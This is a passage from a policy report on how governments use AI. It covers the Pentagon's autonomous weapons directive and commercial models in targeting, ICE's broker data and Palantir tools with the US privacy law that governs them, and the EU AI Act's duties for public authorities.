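NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon until 3 September to revise Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or withheld the new version, as it withheld new targeting doctrine in April. The January 2023 version is therefore the best public guide to the policy.

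That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected (a human "in the loop"). An operator-supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it (a human "on the loop"). Other autonomous weapons need no further human action once someone activates them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating these definitions but keeping the basic scheme.

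All of these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment without approving each shot, by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then releasing a weapon that finds targets itself. If the weapon can't finish within those limits, it must stop or ask for more instructions.

Even military leaders have misunderstood this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel who said in 2021 that the policy required a human in the decision cycle, and calls him "simply wrong". In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS something similar about the directive, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The military may choose to keep a human in the loop, but it could stop doing so at any time.

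The directive's main safeguard is that three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A supervised system that fires by itself to defend a warship from a volley of missiles is exempt from this review, provided that it targets objects and not people. The directive also leaves out cyber weapons and mines, and the deputy secretary can waive most of the review for "urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the policy an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

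For commercial language models, the exclusion of systems "that are not weapon systems" may matter most. A model that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets to an officer probably falls outside the directive, even if the officer approves its suggestions within seconds.

The Pentagon's plans will make it harder to keep requiring human approval for each shot. On 30 September Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operations. The command's organisers plan to ask Congress for new authority, but wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation. Hegseth wants to go from buying thousands of autonomous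 systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. The armed forces would then have more of these systems than people. Many of the systems will not fire at anything, but if a large share did, people would have to make most of their judgments before launch.

### Commercial models in military operations

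There is little public information about how American forces have used commercial models, and much of it is second-hand. The best-documented facts are about access, such as the May agreements for classified networks, and about office work. An October memo started a pilot that will use AI tools to help classify and declassify documents in a department with a paper backlog of about 140 million pages.

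Models have also come closer to combat. NOTUS writes that Claude and ChatGPT can analyse large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets in conflicts such as the 2026 war with Iran. It also repeats a report that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the war's first 24 hours. Even if that is right, we can't infer how long officers had to check each target, because many people work at once and planners may have picked targets weeks earlier. "Helped orchestrate" could also mean anything from proposing a target to editing a schedule.

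In the first days of the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in the city of Minab that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon opened an investigation. Neither account establishes that an AI model suggested the school, but the strike illustrates a risk of relying on human approval alone. If a model chooses a target using an outdated database, an officer who checks the target against the same database will approve the mistake.

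The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. On the same day, it announced a network of AI agents to help commanders manage battles. Its targeting doctrine, which it revised in April without telling the public, says that humans currently initiate each action but describes a future move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, and that such systems raise serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines. It does not provide those guidelines.

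### Who decides what is lawful

The administration answers worries about these uses by pointing to the chain of command. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 describes accountability as running from the American people through their elected president to the soldier. Voters can remove a president, the president can dismiss a commander, and a military court can punish a soldier who breaks the law of war. A single line of responsibility also makes it harder for an officer to blame the software, or for a company and an agency to blame each other. Horowitz, who served under Biden, notes that experts from both parties have long argued for this kind of human responsibility.

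The weakness is in how the chain decides what the law allows. The ban on "unlawful" surveillance forbids only what the law already forbids, and the word "unauthorized" adds little when the executive gives the authorisation. Government lawyers interpret the law first, often in secret, and a court can correct them only if someone brings a case. People rarely sue over surveillance they don't know about, and voters can't judge a classified programme. Where the law is permissive, as it is about personal data that agencies buy from brokers, even an honest interpretation allows a lot of surveillance.

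Under its last clause, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A person whom an agency wrongly tracked could therefore sue under the Constitution or a statute, but not for a breach of NSPM-11. Such clauses are standard, and the Biden memorandum had one too, so its list of prohibited uses was no easier to enforce. Several items on that list also depended on what was "unlawful". Trump then removed the whole list with one sentence, and a later president can remove his pillars the same way.

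Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that this concern is warranted even if one trusts the president. Ministers answered to voters, and officials had legal advice against the scheme, yet it ran for years until a court case stopped it. Horowitz thinks the problem is worse in the United States at present because, in his view, the administration acts as if executive power had no constraints. He argues that a framework based on human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect the other branches.

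Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would set some of them. It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, although NOTUS notes that it does not spell out what that judgment involves. The draft would also bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. This would restore two Biden-era prohibitions in a law that a president could not simply rescind.

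The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate has not taken up the committee's draft, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in November. If Congress doesn't pass one by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and work on a bill starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in the midterm elections.

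## Purchased data and AI analysis in US immigration enforcement

The memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance does not cover personal information that an agency can lawfully buy from brokers. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the country illegally, buys a lot of this information and combines it with government records, often in software made by Palantir. Contracts, court records and a government list of AI uses describe these systems fairly clearly, but there is much less public evidence about how well they work.

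### What ICE has bought

In September 2026 ICE set up a five-year agreement worth up to $125 million with an arm of Thomson Reuters, which sells personal records as well as news. While planning the purchase, ICE asked for vehicle location histories, advertising data, social media activity, financial information and communications records, as well as specialists to build predictive models from this data, according to Biometric Update's *ICE commits more than $21M to Thomson Reuters intelligence and surveillance services*. ICE may not have received everything it asked for, and its public description of the largest order so far, worth almost $20 million, gives little detail. A separate contract gives ICE a commercial database of licence-plate sightings nationwide, which can show where and when a car has been seen.

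Another broker, LexisNexis, sells data to ICE, which can feed it into a Palantir platform, as Cox reports in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (2026). ICE has committed about $303 million to three Palantir orders, according to Banner and Backbone's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*. It also cancelled a planned competition for work on its visa-vetting software and is moving the software onto a Palantir platform, according to Biometric Update's *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry*.

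ICE has some protection against its suppliers. It requires ownership of the data in its new Palantir case-management system, including anything the software infers from that data. Under its plans for the Thomson Reuters agreement, the government would also own any model trained on government information. But if ICE left Palantir, it would still have to rebuild the applications its staff use every day.

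### What the AI does

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, listed more than 200 active uses of AI in January 2026. ICE had added 25 since the previous summer, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*.

The most controversial tool is ELITE, a Palantir app that helps officers decide where to look for people to deport. According to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, the app maps potential targets and provides a dossier on each person, with a "confidence score" for their current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Five ICE officials told Loftus that the app is standard on every deportation officer's phone (*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, 2026).

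Generative AI does only part of this work. According to DHS's inventory entry for ELITE, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, a commercial language model extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, where they are hard to find because the documents are untidy. DHS does not name the model's developer. Ordinary database software could do much of the rest, so a developer's ban on using its models for mass surveillance, like Anthropic's, would not stop such a system from working.

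Palantir also supplies a tool that uses a language model to summarise tips from the public and suggest a category for each, so that staff reach urgent ones sooner. DHS's *Mobile Fortify* describes a phone app that photographs a person's face or fingerprints and sends the images to the border agency, whose systems return possible matches. The app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The European Union restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but Congress has passed no equivalent law.

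The budget office's memorandum M-25-21 presumes that AI used in law enforcement is high-impact, which means agencies must test it and offer appeals. Agencies can overturn the presumption, and DHS did so for 46 active uses, including ELITE. It argued that ELITE's AI only produces addresses, that officers check them, and that the addresses are not a principal basis for an arrest. DHS thus assessed the AI separately from the decisions it informs. Its argument describes the language model fairly, but not the whole app, which directs officers to people and places.

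DHS classified Mobile Fortify as high-impact. ICE had been using the app since May 2025, but in January 2026 the agency was still working on its impact assessment, its fail-safe and a way for people to contest a result. ICE had until April to finish, get a waiver or stop using the app.

### The arrests in Oregon

A lawsuit in Oregon provides the best public evidence about errors. According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, an officer testified that ELITE was "kind of like Google Maps" and plotted people with an "immigration nexus". That term could cover any past contact with the immigration authorities, so the map could include people who had since become citizens. According to testimony, ELITE's leads were "generally speaking" not accurate.

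On 30 October 2025, officers went to an apartment complex in Woodburn that one of them had called "target rich". They checked licence plates there and followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. They stopped it and detained a woman the court calls M-J-M-A-. One officer put her photograph through Mobile Fortify, which returned a "similar person", but he wasn't sure it was her. A second search returned a different person. An ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

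In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that ICE had probably broken the law in Oregon by arresting people without a warrant and without first judging whether each was likely to escape before officers could get one. He ordered ICE to make that judgment before every such arrest in the state and to report regularly on the arrests. The government had argued that new instructions to agents solved the problem, and it appealed on 6 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order does not restrict ICE's use of data, so ICE can still use ELITE to choose where to go.

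Neither ICE nor Palantir has published an error rate, and one cannot be calculated from a single operation. There is also no good measure of the software's success. ICE made a record of more than 51,000 arrests in July 2026, but it had also added over 12,000 employees, so nobody can tell from the total how much the software contributed. Arrests are also a poor measure of accuracy because officers may have arrested the wrong person.

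### Why a purchase can take the place of a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. A warrant requires "probable cause" and must describe the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized. These protections apply here only if the government conducted a "search", which in privacy cases usually means intruding on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

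In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they give to a business. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, let police get someone's bank records, or a list of the numbers they had dialled, without a warrant. It was easier to accept when banks knew little about their customers beyond the cheques they wrote.

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone-location records from phone companies, using a court order that required less than probable cause. The court ruled that this was a search, even though the companies held the records, because a phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes. It left the doctrine in place for ordinary business records.

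The current law on geofence searches comes from *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. In a geofence search, police start with a place instead of a suspect and ask a company which phones were near it at the time of a crime. Police investigating a 2019 robbery in Virginia used a geofence warrant to get location data from Google and identified Okello Chatrie. The court held by six votes to three that getting his data was a search, although the data covered only two hours, as ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) explains. Police therefore generally need a warrant for such data. According to Paul, Weiss, the court left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in this case met the requirements of probable cause and particularity. That question is difficult because a geofence collects data on everyone nearby.

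In both cases, the government made a company hand over the records, whereas a broker sells them willingly. Courts have long let police accept what a private party freely offers, so agencies can argue that a purchase is not a search. A 1986 statute bars phone and internet companies from volunteering most customer records to the government, but it generally does not cover a broker that got similar information from a weather app. An agency might therefore need a warrant to get someone's movements from Google but be able to buy them from a broker without one.

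*Chatrie* offers support both for and against requiring a warrant for purchased data. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) quotes the court describing the intrusion as police "demand[ing]" the information, which a buyer does not do. But Justice Elena Kagan also wrote that ordinary phone use does not mean sharing information that "can be freely passed on to the government", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, and a broker's sale looks a lot like passing it on. Her reasoning seems to favour requiring a warrant for purchased location data, since a person's expectation of privacy hardly depends on whether the government paid. It would give less support to requiring one for purchased addresses or utility records, which reveal less about someone's life. Agencies can keep buying data until a court rules on purchases.

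Such a case may be slow to arrive, because few people learn that their data was bought. And in deportation hearings, unlike in criminal trials, the government can usually use evidence that officers obtained illegally, because the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that the rule excluding such evidence does not apply there.

### Section 702 and the broker bills

Congress is also debating communications that the government collects itself. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the emails and calls of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. The power is for foreign intelligence rather than deportation, but it also reaches people in the United States. If a target in Mexico writes to a cousin in Texas, the agencies get the cousin's replies too, and they may later search the database for the cousin by name.

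Officials say Section 702 has helped disrupt terrorism and revealed ransomware attacks. They think requiring a warrant for searches about Americans is legally unnecessary and too cumbersome, according to LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. A federal judge in New York supported a warrant requirement in December 2024, but the secret court that supervises the programme has rejected the argument for one, as Brookings notes.

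Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the secret court had approved a year of it in March. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the House voted 235 to 191 in April to renew the power until 2029, with criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules and more internal review of FBI searches. In June the Senate refused, by 52 votes to 47, to take up that bill. Existing orders run out on 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has testified that the lapse has not substantially reduced collection, but he wants a renewal soon in case companies stop cooperating.

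Some senators want to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defence bill or another must-pass bill. Whether that would happen was still undecided on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than two dozen groups oppose attaching it because that would avoid a separate vote on warrants. They also want Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' information from brokers.

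No bill that would do this has become law. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Representative Thomas Massie's Surveillance Accountability Act would require federal law enforcement to have probable cause before accessing Americans' private digital data. According to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*, the bill went to committee on 23 April and was still there in mid-November. It expires with this Congress in January unless both chambers pass it. The incoming Democratic majorities may be more willing to require warrants, though some senior Democrats want to renew Section 702 before their party takes over.

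### The cost of reading everyone's file

A rough calculation shows how much labor AI could save in analyzing such data. If a government held a file on each of about 260 million American adults, spending an hour reading each one would take about 144,000 analyst-years, at 1,800 working hours a year. No agency could hire that many analysts for the job, so without AI it would read only the files of people it already had some reason to suspect.

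A model could read all the files. The table assumes each file contains 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, and an analyst costs $100,000 a year. The last row uses OpenAI's November list price for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Reader | Assumed price | Cost of reading 260 million files |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysts, one hour a file | $100,000 per analyst-year | about $14.4 billion |
| A cheap model | $1 per million tokens read | $26 million |
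| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 per million tokens read | $208 million |

Having Astra also write a 1,000-token summary of each person, at $40 per million tokens, would add about $10 million. The total of $218 million is less than ICE has committed to its three Palantir orders. The comparison also overstates how much analysts can read, since few people can read 75,000 words in an hour. If Astra read only the roughly 15,000 words that an analyst could read in that time, its reading would cost about $42 million.

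These figures leave out the cost of buying the data, matching records to the right person and checking the results. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of adults, or 2.6 million people, reviewing each case for an hour would take more than 1,400 analyst-years and cost about $144 million. An agency under pressure to make arrests would be tempted to skip that review. There is no public evidence that ICE or any other American agency has had a model read a file on every adult. The calculation shows only that the cost would no longer prevent an agency from doing so.

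Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were practical, because following somebody for weeks took a large team. He suggested that legislatures might be best placed to respond to the change. In 2026 he dissented in *Chatrie*.

### What enforcement gains, and what it costs other people

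Supporters of these tools point out that Congress wrote the immigration laws and expects the executive to enforce them. If an officer has a removal order and five old addresses for someone, better software could save days of work and keep officers from going to the wrong family's home. Faster sorting of tips could get a report of child abuse or trafficking to an investigator the same day. ICE has also bought Thomson Reuters analysis for its centres on human trafficking and cross-border financial crime. A government that refused to use data that any company can buy might look negligent after a preventable attack.

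The argument is strongest when officers are looking for a particular person for a stated reason, and weaker when they use a map to treat a whole neighbourhood as a lead. The claim that software would let ICE do more with fewer staff also hasn't been tested, because ICE expanded its workforce and its software at the same time.

A lawsuit in Maine shows how the same systems can affect people whom nobody is trying to deport. In January 2026 an ICE agent created records in Palantir's case-management system on eight people who had been observing immigration arrests, according to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*. The government says the agent considered them potential threats to officers. It has acknowledged that his entry about one of them, Carlyn Williams, led to her being stopped at the border in March as she returned from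 Canada. Officers have a legitimate interest in recording real threats, but people who hear that watching an arrest can get them stopped at the border may decide not to watch, even if ICE never intended to discourage them.

Data collected for one purpose can also be used for another. Patients give Medicaid their address so that it can pay for their care, and some may avoid going to a doctor if they think immigration officers will see that address. EPIC (2026) warns that the government now wants to apply AI to information from data brokers and Section 702 surveillance about potentially millions of Americans. Section 702 data have been misused before, when FBI analysts improperly searched them for information about racial-justice protesters in 2020 and about the Capitol riot in January 2021, so who is at risk depends partly on who is in power.

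### Four remedies and how far they would reach

Requiring a warrant for purchased data would have the most direct effect on mass analysis. An officer with good reason to think a particular suspect is at a particular address could get a warrant, but an agency could not show probable cause for 260 million people. Officials object that they often need data at the start of an investigation to find out whether there is probable cause, and a narrow exception for emergencies would not fully answer this objection. The rule would also not cover much of ELITE, which uses the government's own records as well as brokers' data. To cover government records, Congress would have to require a warrant for certain searches, whatever the source of the data.

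A statute could limit the purposes for which agencies use the government's own records. For example, it could bar ICE from using Medicaid addresses except in listed cases, such as a search for someone convicted of a violent crime. The limit would have to apply in every system that received a copy of the data, which is harder to ensure once software has drawn conclusions from the data. If ICE corrected or deleted a record about one of the Maine observers, the new system might still keep a link it had inferred from that record. Existing safeguards are not encouraging, since according to Loftus, DHS never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ELITE.

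Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues that the company's software protects privacy because it can restrict what each official sees and record what they do in an audit log. Both features are useful, but ICE decides how to set them. Officers told Loftus that new recruits could open ELITE before they passed full background checks. Logs can also be incomplete. The FBI's director has claimed that over 99% of the bureau's Section 702 searches follow the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the secret court criticised agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' communications without logging this as a search. Searches missing from the log would not count in the compliance rate, so outside auditors would need to see how the tools work as well as the log entries.

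Privacy-preserving search could let an agency find particular people without taking everyone else's data. In one method, private set intersection, two organisations encrypt their lists so that they can compare entries without reading them. For example, ICE might have the names of 5,000 people with final removal orders, and a state agency might have 10 million addresses. ICE would learn the addresses of people on both lists and nothing about the others, and the state agency need not learn whom ICE was looking for. The method would not correct an old address, and it could not produce ELITE's map of everyone with an immigration history in a neighbourhood. It also protects only people who are not on ICE's list. If ICE could add anyone, it could still search for the whole country, so a judge or another body outside the agency would have to approve the names.

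## The European Union: binding rules and foreign suppliers

The European Union already has some of the protections that American civil-liberties groups want from Congress. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, binds public authorities in all 27 member states and requires police to get outside approval for some uses of AI. But those authorities have to buy most of their frontier models from American companies. A European government can fine these companies or stop buying from them, but it can't easily replace their products.

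The Act divides most duties between the "provider" and the "deployer" of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts its own name on it, while the deployer uses it. A public body can be both at once.

### Banned practices and live facial recognition

The Act has banned some practices outright since February 2025. Among other things, public authorities may not use AI to:

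- score people on their behaviour or personality in ways that lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment;
- predict that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone;
- build facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- infer someone's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data.

The Act also generally bans police from using live biometric identification in public places. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies when police compare people's faces or other biometric data with a database, at a distance and without significant delay. Police may still use live identification to search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist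 attack; or to look for a suspect in a listed serious crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get a judge or an independent authority to approve each use. In an emergency, they can start using the system first and request approval within 24 hours. They may not arrest anyone based on a match alone.

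The rules for searching recordings afterwards are looser than those for live searches and do not apply until December 2027. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police looking for a particular suspect can request approval up to 48 hours after starting, and they need none to first identify a possible suspect from verifiable facts. Every search must be linked to a crime, a threat or a missing person. The same cameras can be used for live and later searches, so which rules apply depends largely on how long the police wait before running the comparison.

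Italy passed a decree in 2026 that lets police use live facial recognition to prevent specific threats or find missing people, according to Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*. Police must create a database for each event and delete it afterwards. These limits closely follow the exceptions in the AI Act. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency still warns of "how quickly measures framed as exceptional can start to feel routine".

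Hungary went much further in March 2025, when its parliament took one week to pass a law letting police use facial recognition to identify protesters, including people who commit the petty offence of attending a banned assembly. Hungary had introduced the technology in 2016 to identify terrorists and international criminals, according to Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026). An offence this minor would not fit the Act's exceptions for live recognition, but its looser rules for later checks of recordings might apply. Police took no action against people who attended the 2025 Pride march. Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told Qubit that the cameras had already made people aware that they could be identified if they took part. Hungary has since changed government, but the new government had not repealed the law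 by September 2026.

### High-risk uses

Authorities may use AI for a longer list of "high-risk" purposes if they meet certain conditions. The list, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes most decisions in which a state has great power over an individual.

| Area | Examples of high-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Benefits | Judging eligibility; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming payments |
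| Policing | Judging the reliability of evidence; assessing someone's risk of offending |
| Migration | Assessing the risk a traveller poses; helping examine asylum and visa applications; identifying people |
| Justice | Helping a judge interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case |

ICE's face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, would probably be high-risk in Europe because it identifies people for immigration control. ELITE, the app that helps ICE find people to deport, is harder to classify. The American government removed it from its high-impact category by arguing that the AI only produces addresses. The EU's Act also exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, but the provider must document its reasons before the system goes into use, and the exemption does not cover AI that profiles people. Police and immigration systems are listed in a non-public part of the EU's register.

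The Act might not have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The EU's older data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), fills part of this gap by restricting fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, whatever technology they use.

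### The national-security exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them (text reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act therefore does not cover a system that a company uses only to analyse intercepted messages for an intelligence agency, or a model used only to suggest targets to an army. If police use the same system to investigate ordinary crime, the Act covers that use.

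National constitutions, human-rights treaties and the laws of war still apply to the systems the Act excludes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in a case about phone and internet data, that a government cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. But the Act would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because it does not cover intelligence surveillance or autonomous weapons. A European defence ministry could face more specific limits on those uses from an American developer's usage policy than from EU law.

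### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules for public authorities were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in July, after the European Parliament had voted for the change by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

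| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission, the EU's executive, can investigate and fine those developers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as benefits, policing, migration and justice |
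| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Agencies have a reason to adopt systems early, because one that starts using a benefits system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design has until August 2030 to comply. A private company in the same position may never have to comply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this "a loophole" in an interview for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026).

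The legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the amendments for the opposite reason in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has gained time without fixing this.

Enforcement against public bodies has hardly begun. Member states had to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 national contact points in March 2026. Each country decides how far its regulators can fine public authorities. No fine against a public body under the Act was publicly known by early December 2026.

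Data-protection law has a longer record. The Dutch regulator fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for using the nationality data of childcare-benefit claimants in a discriminatory way, then €3.7 million in 2022 over an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters. By the time it was fined, the tax administration had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments from them. The fines also only moved money within the state, so the publicity may have mattered more.

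### A benefits agency and an American model

Suppose a national benefits agency wants an AI agent to start deciding unemployment benefit claims in January 2028. It plans to connect an American developer's model to its claims database, add its own instructions and put the agent into service under its own name.

The agency would then be the provider as well as the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The agency could not avoid these duties by having an official sign each decision, because the Commission's *Essential Services* guidance also treats a system that recommends a decision as high-risk. A tool that only summarised medical reports would be exempt if the official had to review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

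Before launch, the agency must:

1. find or obtain a law that allows fully automated decisions with suitable safeguards, or give officials a real role in each decision, and carry out a data-protection assessment;
2. sign a written agreement with the developer covering the information, technical access and help it needs;
3. manage the system's risks, check its data, and make it accurate, secure, well documented and possible for people to oversee;
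4. check the system against the Act, sign a declaration that it complies, add the CE mark used on European products, and register it;
5. assess the effect on fundamental rights, including who could be harmed, how officials will oversee the agent and how people can complain, and send the results to the national regulator;
6. appoint trained staff with the authority to oversee the agent, and tell affected workers and their representatives about it.

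Once the agent is running, the agency must tell claimants that AI is involved in their case, and explain the AI's role to anyone who asks after an adverse decision. It must monitor the results and keep logs for at least six months. If the agency has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the agent and tell the regulator. It must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

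The developer has separate duties for the underlying model. It must document the model, give companies and agencies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. For the most powerful models, it must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties do not make the developer responsible for deciding a claim correctly. The agency is responsible for that, even though it probably cannot inspect the model's weights or training data.

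The Act also gives the developer a reason to rule out the use of its system for benefits decisions. Under the amended text, the provider of a general-purpose system does not have to help others turn it into a high-risk one if it has clearly stated that the system must not be used that way. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that, under draft guidance, makers of multi-purpose systems should either exclude high-risk uses consistently in their contracts and marketing or take on the heavier duties themselves. The American government, by contrast, is trying to remove suppliers' use restrictions from its contracts. A European agency may have to negotiate an exception to such restrictions or pay a contractor willing to be the provider.

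The think tank CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that AI systems change often and that a change can trigger new duties. If a developer retired the version an agency had tested, the agency would have to test the replacement and might have to repeat the formal compliance check.

The agency checks its own compliance and notifies the regulator of its rights assessment, but it doesn't need outside approval before it starts using the agent. Managers as determined as those behind Robodebt could complete these steps and still deploy a bad system. But they would have to put their reasons in writing, and claimants would have a right to an explanation, which should make the mistake easier to prove.

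### What a foreign supplier or government could do

A system that complies with every rule can still stop working if the supplier withdraws it. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

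A supplier can also decide on its own to withdraw a service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after a review supported parts of a press report about mass surveillance of Palestinians. A civil-liberties group may welcome that decision, while a European defence minister may worry that a supplier could do the same to their ministry. Both episodes involved the kind of hosted service through which ministries use frontier models, though neither involved a frontier model in a European ministry. The US government could also restrict exports of the models themselves.

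The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a company under their jurisdiction controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them with keys that only they hold. This helps less with a hosted model, which normally has to process text in readable form.

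### Europe's attempts to buy independence

European governments have started to pay for alternatives to foreign suppliers. In October 2025 the Commission opened a tender worth up to €180 million over six years for cloud services for EU institutions. The Commission scores bidders on eight measures of sovereignty, including which country's law they are subject to and who controls their technology and supply chain. A supplier whose only link to Europe is storing data there would do badly on some of these.

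France has gone furthest in buying European models. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer, to run its models on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry did not announce a price. In November 2025, France and Germany had said they planned an agreement with Mistral and the German software company SAP for public administration. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. The total was large for a European start-up but small compared with what American developers spend.

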